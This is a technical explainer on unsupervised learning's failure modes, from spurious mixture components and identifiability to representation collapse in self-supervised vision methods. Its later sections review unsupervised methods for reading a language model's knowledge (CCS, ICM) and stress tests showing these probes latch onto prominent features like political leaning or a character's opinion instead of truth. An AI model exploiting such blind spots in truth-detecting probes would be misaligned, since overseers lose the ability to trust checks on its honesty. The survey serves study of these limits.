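The preference for regularity is even clearer in the dependency model. In a phrase like "the old house", the correct analysis attaches both "the" and "old" to "house". But this model assigns lower probability when words differ in how many others attach to them, and it can fit such phrases perfectly with a chain in which "the" attaches to "old" and "old" to "house". EM moved towards the chain, and the variance in the number of words attached to a noun fell from 1.38 to 0.41.

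Part of the measured loss of accuracy comes from inconsistent labels rather than real mistakes by EM. The linguists had tagged words like "stock-index" sometimes as nouns and sometimes as adjectives, and EM tended to make them all adjectives. Inconsistent labels don't explain the "#" category or the chains.

### One skewed group, two categories

Even in a plain mixture model, likelihood can favour categories that don't exist if the real groups have a different shape from the assumed one. Suppose a workshop does only one kind of repair, and job times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1 hour, so short jobs are common and longer ones increasingly rare. A single normal curve fits these times badly because it is symmetrical. Its best average log density is −1.42 per job.

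A model with two normal categories fits better. One category covers 82 percent of jobs, with an average of 0.62 hours and a standard deviation of 0.46. The other covers 18 percent, with an average of 2.7 hours and a standard deviation of 1. The average log density rises to −1.20, a gain of about 0.22 per job. The second category is just the long tail of the first, though the manager might call the two "routine" and "major" repairs.

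The usual protection against surplus categories is a penalty for extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts half the logarithm of the number of data points from the log-likelihood for each parameter. A second category adds three parameters (a share, an average and a standard deviation), which increases the penalty by 6.9 for 100 jobs and 10.4 for 1,000. But it also raises the log-likelihood by about 22 for 100 jobs and 220 for 1,000. Two categories therefore score better than one under BIC, by a margin that grows with more data.

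In *A fast and efficient Modal EM algorithm for Gaussian mixtures*, Scrucca (2020) drew 500 points from two groups, on average a third from a normal distribution and the rest from a skewed one. Selecting the number of categories by BIC gave three, two of which split the skewed group. The fitted density still had only two peaks, so Scrucca's method moves each point uphill to the nearest peak and groups points that reach the same one. This recovers the two groups in this example, but it requires the user to accept that a group is a peak in the density.

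In psychology the error can produce false types of people. Researchers use growth mixture models to sort patients or pupils by how their scores change over time. Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020), in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, point out that a mixture of normal curves can be used either to find subgroups or to approximate an oddly shaped distribution. Only the first use justifies naming the categories, yet researchers choose the number of categories with the same statistics in both cases. They simulated 6,000 data sets that each contained one group, varying the skewness and sample size. Of the four kinds of model they tried, only the one that allowed for both skewness and heavy tails found a false second group less than 5 percent of the time at every skewness and sample size.

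More flexible categories help when the real groups are skewed. In *A Bayesian approach for clustering skewed data* (2020), a mixture with skewed categories chose the right number of groups in 99 of 100 simulated data sets, while ordinary Gaussian mixtures could not do so reliably. *Hierarchical shot-noise Cox process mixtures for clustering across groups* (2025) instead lets one group consist of several normal curves. On pairs of skewed groups, this method's agreement with the best achievable grouping (where 1 is perfect) was 0.999 when the tails pointed towards each other. It fell to 0.839 when both tails pointed the same way, presumably because one group's tail then runs into the other group.

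*The interplay of signal-to-noise ratio and variance misspecification in Gaussian mixtures* (2026) warns that assuming even a mildly wrong variance can change which averages the fit targets. In the fish example, if the user assumes a standard deviation of 2 centimetres instead of 1, EM moves both averages to 12 and no longer separates the two species. Assuming that measurements are uncorrelated within a category has the opposite effect. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) found that models with this assumption split the larger groups into several smaller ones.

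### How much more data helps

More data should at least reduce estimation error. To measure estimation error separately from approximation error, Liang and Klein used data generated by a model of the same form as the one being trained. They fitted the hidden Markov model to real labelled sentences, then generated artificial sentences from it. Because they knew the true parameters, they could check how closely training on the artificial sentences recovered them.

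They measure distance as the average difference between the true and learned probabilities, giving more weight to the probabilities that the model uses often. Because the numbering of the hidden categories is arbitrary, they need the numbering that gives the smallest distance. Computing that distance exactly takes too long, so they report a lower and an upper bound on it.

| Artificial sentences | Distance, with labels | Distance, without labels |
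|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.003 to 0.005 | 0.022 to 0.049 |
| 5,000 | 0.0006 to 0.001 | 0.018 to 0.039 |
| 50,000 | 0.0003 to 0.0005 | 0.008 to 0.016 |
| 500,000 | 0.00009 to 0.0002 | 0.002 to 0.004 |

Half a million unlabelled sentences brought the model about as close to the truth as 500 labelled ones. Even this comparison favours unlabelled training, because Liang and Klein started EM from the labelled estimate to keep it away from poor optima. But the error does shrink, and more sentences would probably reduce it further.

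To measure optimisation error, they compared those runs with runs that started from nearly equal probabilities, without help from labels. On small samples the unaided runs were clearly less accurate. As the artificial data grew, both kinds of run reached about 90 percent accuracy for the hidden Markov model and 85 percent for the dependency model. For the phrase grammar, the unaided runs were still 10 points less accurate at 50,000 sentences, the largest size they tried. The gap for the hidden Markov model also narrowed on real newspaper text.

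This was surprising because researchers generally regarded EM as prone to getting stuck. Liang and Klein suggest that larger samples contain less noise and so make the likelihood surface smoother, though they do not claim that the poor optima disappear. The gap in distance from the true parameters also closed less decisively than the gap in accuracy, so two models can tag about equally well while one has learned worse probabilities.

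### Local maxima that more data cannot remove

Even with unlimited data and a model of the right form, EM does not always find the true categories. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed this for Gaussian mixtures with three or more categories, equal shares, and equal, known, round spreads, disproving an open conjecture that EM would always succeed in such cases. With two categories, experiments had found no bad local maxima, but nobody had proved that there were none.

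Jin and colleagues' counterexample has three categories on a line, two fairly close together and one very far away. Suppose EM starts with one centre near the close pair and two near the distant category. The single centre settles midway between the pair, and the other two share the distant category. Moving one of those two across the gap would eventually improve the fit, but every small step in that direction lowers the likelihood. EM gets stuck as it did with the four beans, but here the sample is infinite. Moving the categories further apart increases the difference between the likelihood at this local maximum and the best likelihood without limit.

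If the program picks its starting centres at random from the data, it begins with this bad arrangement 2 times in 9, so a few restarts would almost certainly solve the problem. With more categories, restarting can become impractical. Jin and colleagues construct mixtures whose categories form two distant clusters, each of which contains two smaller clusters, and so on down to pairs. Unless every centre starts on the same side, a random start succeeds only if it divides the centres correctly at every level. By their recursion, the chance of success is at most about 20 percent for 8 categories, 2 percent for 16 and 0.02 percent for 32.

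These mixtures are worst cases, so they don't contradict Liang and Klein's results with 45 categories, but they rule out a general guarantee that more data or a modest number of restarts will be enough. Jin and colleagues recommend choosing the starting centres more carefully, for example from a rough estimate by another method. If one run finds a better optimum, researchers can recognise it by its higher likelihood. Comparing likelihoods doesn't help with approximation error, though. In Merialdo's experiment with all the tagged sentences, it would have selected the tagger that made 818 more mistakes.

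## When the data fit several answers equally well

Likelihood can't be used to choose between two models that give every possible data set the same probability. In the fish example, EM can reach either of two such models, one that calls the shorter fish species 1 and the longer fish species 2, and one that swaps the names. Both group the same fish together, so it doesn't matter which one the user gets. With 45 categories there are about 10^56 ways to assign the names, and the choice among them is just as harmless.

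Other ties do matter. Suppose a gardener plants one seed from each of a thousand packets and half of the seeds come up. Half the packets may be fresh and half dead, or all the packets may be alike, with every seed having a 50 percent chance. Both explanations predict the same result, and planting one seed from each of a million more packets won't show which is right, but planting two seeds from each packet will. If half the packets are dead, both seeds from a packet will come up or neither will. If the packets are all alike, about half of them will produce exactly one seedling.

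A model is identifiable if different settings of its parameters always give different distributions of the data, so that enough data would single out one setting. In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) note that this definition is too strict for practical use. Researchers usually settle for identifiability "up to" some change, such as renaming or rescaling. Whether a change is harmless depends on what the user wants from the model. Changes that are not harmless cause what Liang and Klein call identifiability error.

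### Rotating the hidden factors

Suppose each picture in a collection shows a grey disc, and two hidden factors, size and brightness, vary from picture to picture. Let z₁ and z₂ be the size and brightness of a disc, measured in standard deviations from the average, and assume that they are independent and follow standard normal distributions. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) × exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

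This depends only on the distance from the origin, so a chart of all the discs shows a round cloud. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², the density formula stays the same, and the new factors are also independent and standard normal. But increasing u₁ makes a disc larger and brighter, while increasing u₂ makes it larger and dimmer.

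A model with these mixed factors can generate exactly the same pictures by undoing the rotation before it draws the disc. A disc one standard deviation above average in both size and brightness has z = (1, 1) and u = (1.41, 0), and the density is 0.059 at both points. The same holds for every disc and every angle of rotation, so no number of pictures can reveal the original axes. A user who wants to control size alone may get a control that changes both size and brightness by 0.71 standard deviations per unit.

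Researchers call a representation disentangled if each of its numbers follows a single hidden factor. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that the ambiguity arises for any two or more independent factors that have a probability density, not only for round clouds. Infinitely many one-to-one functions leave the factors' joint distribution unchanged but mix the factors completely, so that every new factor depends on every old one almost everywhere.

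If two factors are spread evenly over a square, for instance, one can stretch each axis until its values follow a normal distribution, rotate the resulting round cloud, and squeeze the axes back. The points fill the square evenly again, but each coordinate now depends on both of the original ones. A learning method trained only on the pictures can't determine which set of factors produced them, and its representation can't be disentangled for both sets.

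### Twelve thousand models

The theorem applies when nothing restricts the model or the data. Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure that favours the right factors, so they also tested existing methods. They trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods with six settings each, seven sets of pictures and 50 random seeds (numbers that determine a run's random starting point). All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, a model that learns to reconstruct each picture from a set of numbers, ten in this study. Training also pushes those numbers towards a simple distribution, such as independent standard normals.

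The true factors behind these pictures were known, so Locatello and colleagues could score how well each representation separated them. On average, the method explained only 37 percent of the variation in scores. Method and setting together explained 59 percent, and the seed accounted for the rest. In many cases a lucky run with a bad setting scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one.

Good runs are also hard to recognise without labels. Locatello and colleagues compared the scores with several quantities that require no labels, including the reconstruction error, and found no consistent relationship. They also tried choosing the method and setting that had scored best on a labelled set of pictures. On the same pictures with a new seed, this choice did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7 percent of trials. The figure fell to 59.3 percent on different pictures, and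 to 54.9 percent, hardly better than chance, when the measure of disentanglement was different too. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of the study, points out that the measures themselves don't always agree on what counts as disentangled.

The seed's influence doesn't directly confirm the theorem, because different seeds can also lead to different local optima. Mixed factors may do little harm if the user has some labels for the final task, since a classifier trained on those labels can recombine the numbers. Locatello and colleagues compared the accuracy of classifiers trained on 100 and on 10,000 labelled examples, and found no reliable sign that disentangled representations reduce the need for labels. The ambiguity matters more to someone who wants to interpret or control the individual numbers.

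### Assumptions that settle the question

If the discs' size and brightness are each spread evenly over a range, the cloud is a square. A rotation tilts the square, but its edges still show where the original axes were. In linear independent component analysis, which assumes that the observations are weighted sums of independent, non-Gaussian factors, this kind of evidence is enough to recover the factors, though not their order or scale. The evidence is insufficient for the stretch-and-rotate construction only because that construction bends the axes, which a weighted sum can't do.

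Another option is to record something else about each observation, such as the day it was made. Suppose someone took half of the disc pictures on a second day, when the lighting was less steady and brightness had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The cloud for that day is an ellipse. On the 45-degree axes, the covariance between u₁ and u₂ is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they are no longer independent. If the user assumes that the true factors are independent on each day, this rules out the rotated model without any labels for size or brightness. Kivva and colleagues credit Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) with a general result of this type, in which an extra observed variable makes a deep model identifiable up to certain transformations.

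Kivva and colleagues show that this extra variable isn't always necessary. In their model, the hidden factors follow a mixture of normal distributions with any number of categories, and a function turns them into the data, possibly with added noise from a known distribution. The function must be piecewise affine, meaning it is made of flat pieces joined together, as in many common neural networks. Their result doesn't require observing any data point's category or knowing how many categories there are.

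Their weakest result identifies the distribution of the hidden factors up to an affine transformation, which can stretch, shift or rotate them. This rules out the curved distortions in Locatello's theorem but not the rotation of the discs. Under stronger conditions on the mixture and the function, only the order, scale and starting point of the factors remain undetermined. The strongest version also recovers the hidden categories.

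Kivva and colleagues stress that these assumptions don't limit what the model can represent, since enough flat pieces can approximate any curve. But this flexibility probably makes the guarantee less useful in practice. If flat pieces can approximate the true function, they can also approximate a badly mixed alternative, and telling two nearly identical distributions apart may take an enormous amount of data. The theorem also assumes that the data came from such a model, which the user generally can't verify.

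### Looking for truth in a language model

A similar ambiguity arises when researchers look for a language model's knowledge in its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A model may produce a popular falsehood even though its activations contain information about the right answer. A way to extract that information without labels would be especially valuable for questions that people can't answer themselves. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed such a method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

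CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are bats birds? Yes" and "Are bats birds? No", and records the activations for both. From each it subtracts the average for texts with the same ending, since otherwise the last word would be the most obvious difference. A probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, then gives each text a probability of being true. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average over all questions of

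loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can minimise this loss. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number, and do the reverse for "No". "Are bats birds?" has 12 letters, so p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0. Both terms of the loss are zero, the lowest possible value, but the answer is wrong.

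Less confident probes have the same problem. Swapping p(yes) and p(no) for any question reverses the answer and leaves the loss unchanged, so for any possible set of answers, each probe has a counterpart that gives those answers with the same loss. Swapping them for all questions at once turns every "true" into "false". This only exchanges the labels, but someone who wants to know whether bats are birds needs the labels to be correct. Burns and colleagues assume that the user can tell which labeling is correct, which requires at least a little outside information.

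The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A weighted sum of activations may be unable to count letters, and some features are much easier to find than others. So Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice. They compared it with k-means and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most and doesn't use negation.

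In the first test, the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla processed film reviews, and the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. All three methods did well on the ordinary reviews. Farquhar and colleagues then added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each review, and accuracy at telling positive from negative fell to chance, 50 percent. PCA and k-means now mostly sorted the reviews by the added word. So did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, and some of these probes did so perfectly.

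Real data sets are unlikely to have such endings, so Farquhar and colleagues next tested something more natural, the opinion of a character called Alice, which they also assigned at random. The methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment, though the researchers acknowledge that the methods may have detected only whether her word matched the one at the end of the text. In a subtler version, the task was to identify a text's topic, and according to the instructions, Alice always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics, while PCA and k-means remained accurate.

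Probes trained with labels worked well in all of these tests, so the activations contained the right answer, but the unsupervised methods picked out a more prominent feature. CCS and PCA also agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict, which suggests that the negation term contributes little.

Burns replies that only a few features will behave like truth, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this. Tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs is roughly consistent under negation. More consistency rules would exclude letter counts and random words, but probably not the beliefs of a person who is coherent but wrong.

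### Labels that predict each other

More recent methods look for coherence across a whole set of answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

score = α × (sum of log P(each label, given all the other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions)

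The model computes the probabilities from a prompt that contains the other examples and their labels. The number α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or revises one at a time. It repairs any contradictions and keeps changes that raise the score. It occasionally keeps one that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Each pair must have one true and one false claim, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Two of these sets combine honesty with cheating or lying with correct code, so their labels predict each other poorly. The other two are coherent, one favouring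 honesty and correct code and the other favouring lying and cheating. Logic doesn't decide between these two, just as density didn't decide between the answers for the discs. The pretrained model breaks the tie because it already assigns a higher probability to "honesty is more harmless" being true.

On several tasks this works well. A model trained on ICM's labels judged solutions to school mathematics problems with 77.0 percent accuracy, compared with 78.1 percent for one trained on correct labels. For judging answers to TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, the accuracies were 90.9 and 92.0 percent. For judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, a model trained on ICM's labels reached 68.0 percent, compared with 65.5 percent for one trained on human annotators' labels.

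Without the check for contradictions, the search can raise the score by giving every example the same label. This almost always happened in the helpfulness task but rarely with TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM couldn't solve. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which was better. ICM's labels were no better than random guesses, because nothing in the pretrained model favours poems that mention the sun.

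Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) support this reading with theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They treat ICM and related methods as searches for the answers that are jointly most probable under the pretrained model, and argue that the missing supervision comes from pretraining. Their main theorem is that the best model for this purpose is the one closest to the process that generates the correct answers. But the theorem concerns learning with some labels, and the extension to learning with none is partly a conjecture. On this account, if a wrong set of answers is more probable under the pretrained model than the right one, searching harder for coherence won't correct the error.

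Some of the improvement may have little to do with coherence. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues gave models example questions with random labels. This alone closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones, presumably because the examples show the model what kind of answer to give. The most useful parts of ICM were the check for contradictions and the reuse of the model's earlier answers as new examples.

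### Stress tests with more prominent features

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the benchmarks in these studies are favourable because true and false examples are about equally common, every question has an answer, and no other feature is more prominent than truth. They removed these advantages one at a time and tested CCS, PCA and a method related to ICM that needs less compute and reuses the model's answers as examples, but they did not test ICM itself.

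First they gave models two solutions to each mathematics problem, one correct and one incorrect, and marked one at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the mark was a character agreeing with the solution, less than 5 when it was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense. This ordering fits the idea that the methods find whatever is most prominent to the model, since a character's agreement is probably more prominent than a change of tense.

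A test with politicians' statements from a fact-checking website is more worrying, because the competing feature was already in the data. In the prompt, researchers asked whether each statement was factually correct. For every method except one that combined many PCA directions, the answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. When the researchers asked for the political leaning instead, every method did well.

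Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics with political value judgements, which have no factually correct answer. The methods were about as confident on the value judgements as on the mathematics, so a user couldn't rely on confidence to tell which questions had a factually correct answer. Unbalanced data did not always hurt performance. CCS and PCA did at least as well when trained only on incorrect mathematical solutions as when trained on a balanced set, but they did clearly worse when trained only on correct ones. Adding supervision from a simple task with known answers, identifying the larger number, sometimes helped but did not reliably solve any of the three problems.

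### Different features from different seeds

People also use unsupervised learning to list everything a language model represents. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each set of the model's activations as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, then rebuilds the activations from that list. Researchers call the entries features, and many of them respond to something recognisable, such as percent signs after numbers. Some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features this way, which might make it possible to check that the model will never lie.

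Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on a small language model, Pythia 160M. Each had about 33,000 features and saw the same data in the same order, and only the random seeds differed. Because the order of the features is arbitrary, they first paired features across the two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its incoming and outgoing weights both matched those of the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions.

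Two runs shared only 42 percent of their features. Across nine runs with different seeds, about 35 percent of the features in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. Two runs of a larger autoencoder, with 131,000 features and trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. Earlier studies had found more than 90 percent agreement, but they used smaller autoencoders and a different design, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable.

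They attribute the differences to local optima. This makes the problem less absolute than the rotation of the discs, where all the alternatives fit exactly equally well. Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, while more features reduced it. The shared features tended to be easier to interpret, but some of the unshared ones also had clear meanings. One run contained a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other run responded to something unrelated. Someone who had trained only the second autoencoder would not have known that this feature was missing.

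## Learned representations that collapse or rely on shortcuts

A sparse autoencoder has to rebuild a model's activations from its features, so it can't discard everything about them. Training on two altered views of one picture has no such requirement. The simplest loss is the squared distance between the representations that the network, f, gives the two views:

loss = |f(view 1) − f(view 2)|²

Researchers hope the network will make the views agree by representing what they have in common, such as the animal in the photograph. But the network can also make them agree by giving every photograph the same representation. Suppose it represents two views of a fox as (2.0, 1.0) and (2.1, 0.8), for a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it instead returned (0, 0) for every picture, the loss would be zero, the lowest possible, but the representations would be useless. Training can reach this outcome in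 small steps, because shrinking every representation to a tenth of its size cuts the loss to a hundredth.

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, saw collapse when they removed a safeguard called stop-gradient from their method. Training quickly reached the lowest possible loss, but accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, fell to 0.1 percent, the same as random guessing. A collapsed network can be a worse basis for a classifier than an untrained one. In *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026), classifiers built on a collapsed network averaged 31 percent accuracy, compared with 54 percent for those built on a network with random parameters.

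A representation can also collapse partly. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes complete collapse, where every input gets the same representation, from dimensional collapse, where the representations vary but fill only some of the available dimensions. For example, if the second number in a two-number representation is always twice the first, all the points lie on a line, so the network uses only one of its two dimensions.

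### Trivial solutions in DeepCluster

Collapse can also occur in methods that train a network to predict clusters of its own representations. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such method, DeepCluster. It groups the network's representations with k-means, trains the network to predict the cluster numbers as pseudo-labels, and then clusters again. The first round can work because even an untrained network's representations carry some information about the images. A classifier trained on them reaches about 12 percent accuracy on ImageNet, far above chance.

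Cluster labels are easiest to predict when all pictures are in one cluster, and the basic procedure does not prevent clusters from becoming empty. When a cluster becomes empty, DeepCluster picks another cluster at random, makes a slightly shifted copy of its centre, and divides its pictures between the two centres. A similar failure, called answer collapse, can occur in language models that are rewarded when their answers agree with each other: they settle on a single answer.

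A network can ignore its input even when no cluster is empty. Suppose 991 of 1,000 pictures are in one cluster and the other nine are each in a separate cluster. A network that always predicts the large cluster is right 99.1 percent of the time. Caron and colleagues avoid this by sampling pictures evenly across clusters during training. Each of the ten clusters then supplies a tenth of the examples, so that prediction is right only 10 percent of the time.

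With these fixes, the clusters matched ImageNet's classes more closely as training went on. Caron and colleagues did not train on the class labels, but they used a labelled task on other pictures to choose the settings. The best number of clusters was 10,000, ten times the number of classes. Another way to make constant predictions less likely is to take the labels from a different kind of data. *Self-Supervised Learning by Cross-Modal Audio-Video Clustering* (2019) trained a video network on clusters of the soundtrack and an audio network on clusters of the images, and found no empty clusters.

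### Contrast with other pictures

The most direct defence is to reward differences between pictures as well as agreement between views. SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, does this. In the version of the loss that Jing and colleagues analyse, z and z′ are the representations of two views of one picture, and the zⱼ are those of the other pictures in the batch:

loss = −log [ exp(−|z − z′|²/2) / (exp(−|z − z′|²/2) + sum over j of exp(−|z − zⱼ|²/2)) ]

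If every picture has the same representation, all the distances are zero. With 256 pictures in the batch, the fraction is then 1/256 and the loss is log 256, or about 5.5. If instead the two views agree exactly and every other picture is at a squared distance of 20, the loss is about 0.01, so a constant function is no longer a good solution. But contrastive methods work less well when there are fewer pictures to compare, as Lee and Lee (2025) note in *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient*, probably because cruder differences are then enough to tell the pictures apart.

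A model trained to push pictures apart can still fail to spread them over all the dimensions. When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet with 128 numbers per picture, the variance along some directions fell to almost zero. They identify two causes, which they prove for simple linear networks.

The first is strong alteration of the pictures. In a one-layer network, the weight on a feature grows or shrinks in proportion to

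(variance between pictures) − (variance added by the alterations)

where both variances give more weight to pairs that the network still confuses. If photographs vary in brightness with a variance of 1 and the software changes brightness with a variance of 4, the difference is −3, and the weight on brightness shrinks towards zero. This may be what the user wants, since altering brightness is a way of telling the network that brightness doesn't matter. It is harmful if the user later needs that feature.

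The second cause applies even when the alterations are mild, if the network has two or more layers. The strength of a direction is then the product of one weight from each layer, and each weight grows in proportion to its own size times the square of the other. If both weights start at 0.1, they initially grow at a thousandth of the rate they would if both started at 1. Weak directions therefore stay much weaker than strong ones, and the representation ends up using only the strong ones.

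Researchers usually add a small network called a projector, calculate the loss on its output, and discard it after training. Jing and colleagues found that the representation fed into the projector kept its dimensions, while the representation of a network trained without a projector suffered dimensional collapse. The collapse therefore seems to happen in the projector instead of the part of the network that researchers keep. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) cites several studies that link dimensional collapse to poorer results on later tasks.

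### Stop-gradient, variance and covariance

Chen and He's method, SimSiam, trains on two views of the same picture without contrasting them with other pictures. It passes one view through the network and then a small predictor, and compares the result with the network's representation of the other view. A stop-gradient makes training treat this second representation as a fixed target, so each step adjusts the weights to move the prediction towards the target, ignoring how the target would move. The two views then swap roles.

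A constant function still gets the best possible loss, so stop-gradient only makes training less likely to reach one. Stop-gradient also needs the predictor to prevent collapse. Suppose the network gives two views the values 1 and 3. Ordinary training moves both towards 2. With stop-gradient but no predictor, one half of the loss moves the 1 towards 3 and the other half moves the 3 towards 1, so the values still converge and the network still collapses. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) attributes this argument to Chen and He.

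With both the predictor and stop-gradient in place, SimSiam's representations stayed spread out and accuracy rose steadily. Chen and He suggest that the procedure implicitly solves a different optimisation problem from the one the loss describes. According to Jing and colleagues, later theoretical work found that the predictor prevents complete collapse by aligning with the main directions of variation in its input, but experiments still found dimensional collapse in methods of this kind. Lee and Lee modify stop-gradient so that it also has some of the effect of contrast, and report that SimSiam then avoids collapse even without a predictor.

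VICReg adds two penalties to the loss. The variance term penalizes any number in the representation whose standard deviation across the batch is below 1, such as a constant. The covariance term penalizes correlation between any two numbers, such as when one is always twice the other. Redundant numbers can still avoid both penalties. If one number, z, follows a standard normal distribution, a second number equal to (z² − 1)/√2 has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with z, yet it adds no information.

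Training can be sensitive to the balance between such terms. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) added VICReg's penalties to a different two-view method, I-JEPA, in the same proportions as the original VICReg paper, and training became unstable in both runs.

### LeJEPA and its later tests

Balestriero and LeCun (2025) object in *LeJEPA* that a network can satisfy some of these safeguards with a degenerate representation, and that others depend on careful tuning or lack a theoretical explanation. They propose combining agreement between views with a single penalty, SIGReg, that pushes the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian, a many-dimensional version of the round cloud in the disc example.

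Balestriero and LeCun argue for this target because the people training a network usually don't know what others will use it for. If one number in a representation varies much less than the rest, a classifier needs a large weight to use it, and the usual penalty on large weights discourages that. They prove that for any uneven cloud, there is some task on which a classifier trained with this penalty has a larger bias than it would with a round cloud containing the same features. However, as with the discs, rotating a round cloud doesn't change the fit, so each number need not correspond to a single factor.

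A cloud of points is an isotropic Gaussian if and only if its projection onto every line is a standard normal distribution, so SIGReg projects a batch onto many random lines and measures how far each set of projections is from standard normal. For a range of values of t, it averages exp(i × t × projection) over the pictures and compares the average with e^(−t²/2), the value for a standard normal. At t = 1 the target is 0.61. If every picture sits at zero, the average is 1 and the squared gap is 0.15. The test can also detect the redundant number (z² − 1)/√2, because it doesn't follow a normal distribution.

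Balestriero and LeCun report that LeJEPA trained stably on more than 60 network designs and reached 79 percent accuracy on ImageNet with a large network. They also found that LeJEPA's training loss correlates strongly with later accuracy, which could help people choose between models without labels.

Other researchers have confirmed that SIGReg prevents complete collapse. *LeAVJEPA* (2026) applies the method to sound and video. When SIGReg was removed, the agreement loss fell to zero and the representations shrank to a point. Training on SIGReg alone left the views unaligned. *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) warns against starting with a low learning rate because, in the researchers' experience, the network can collapse before SIGReg takes effect. In the time-series study, every positive SIGReg weight the researchers tried prevented collapse and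 raised classification accuracy to about 60 percent. But the trained networks made larger errors than the untrained one on all five forecasting data sets.

The evidence on dimensional collapse is more mixed. In *Drive vs. Decay*, adding SIGReg to I-JEPA raised the effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the network uses, from 107 to 186. In *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), adding a second SIGReg penalty before the projector made the representation look more Gaussian, but most of its variance remained in a few directions.

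Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, tested whether SIGReg can detect missing dimensions. They built batches of 256 representations, each with 64 numbers, that filled only 48 dimensions, and adjusted them to minimize SIGReg. Every batch passed as an isotropic Gaussian and scored closer to the target than genuine Gaussian samples did. Of the batches that filled only 32 dimensions, 90 percent also passed. Using more random lines didn't help.

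They explain this by comparing two sources of variation. When only r of d dimensions are in use, the variance of the projections differs from line to line by an amount that they calculate as

2(d − r) / (r(d + 2))

For d = 64 and r = 48, this is 0.010. Even with a perfect Gaussian, the variance measured along a line fluctuates by about 2/n for a batch of n pictures, or 0.008 for n = 256, so the collapse is hard to distinguish from sampling noise. With 1,024 pictures the noise falls to 0.002, and SIGReg correctly rejected the batches with 48 dimensions.

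These batches were artificial, but Das and Chaudhari also found that the effective dimension of real LeJEPA representations stayed well below the number of available dimensions throughout training. They don't think this is necessarily bad. Balestriero and LeCun's argument concerns the worst possible task, and real tasks may benefit from an uneven cloud. Das and Chaudhari proposed a rival penalty and tested several versions of it on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. A version that enforced the Gaussian more strictly raised accuracy from 78.9 to 80.0 percent. Dropping one of the Gaussian's requirements, that a representation's length be independent of its direction, raised it to 81.0 percent.

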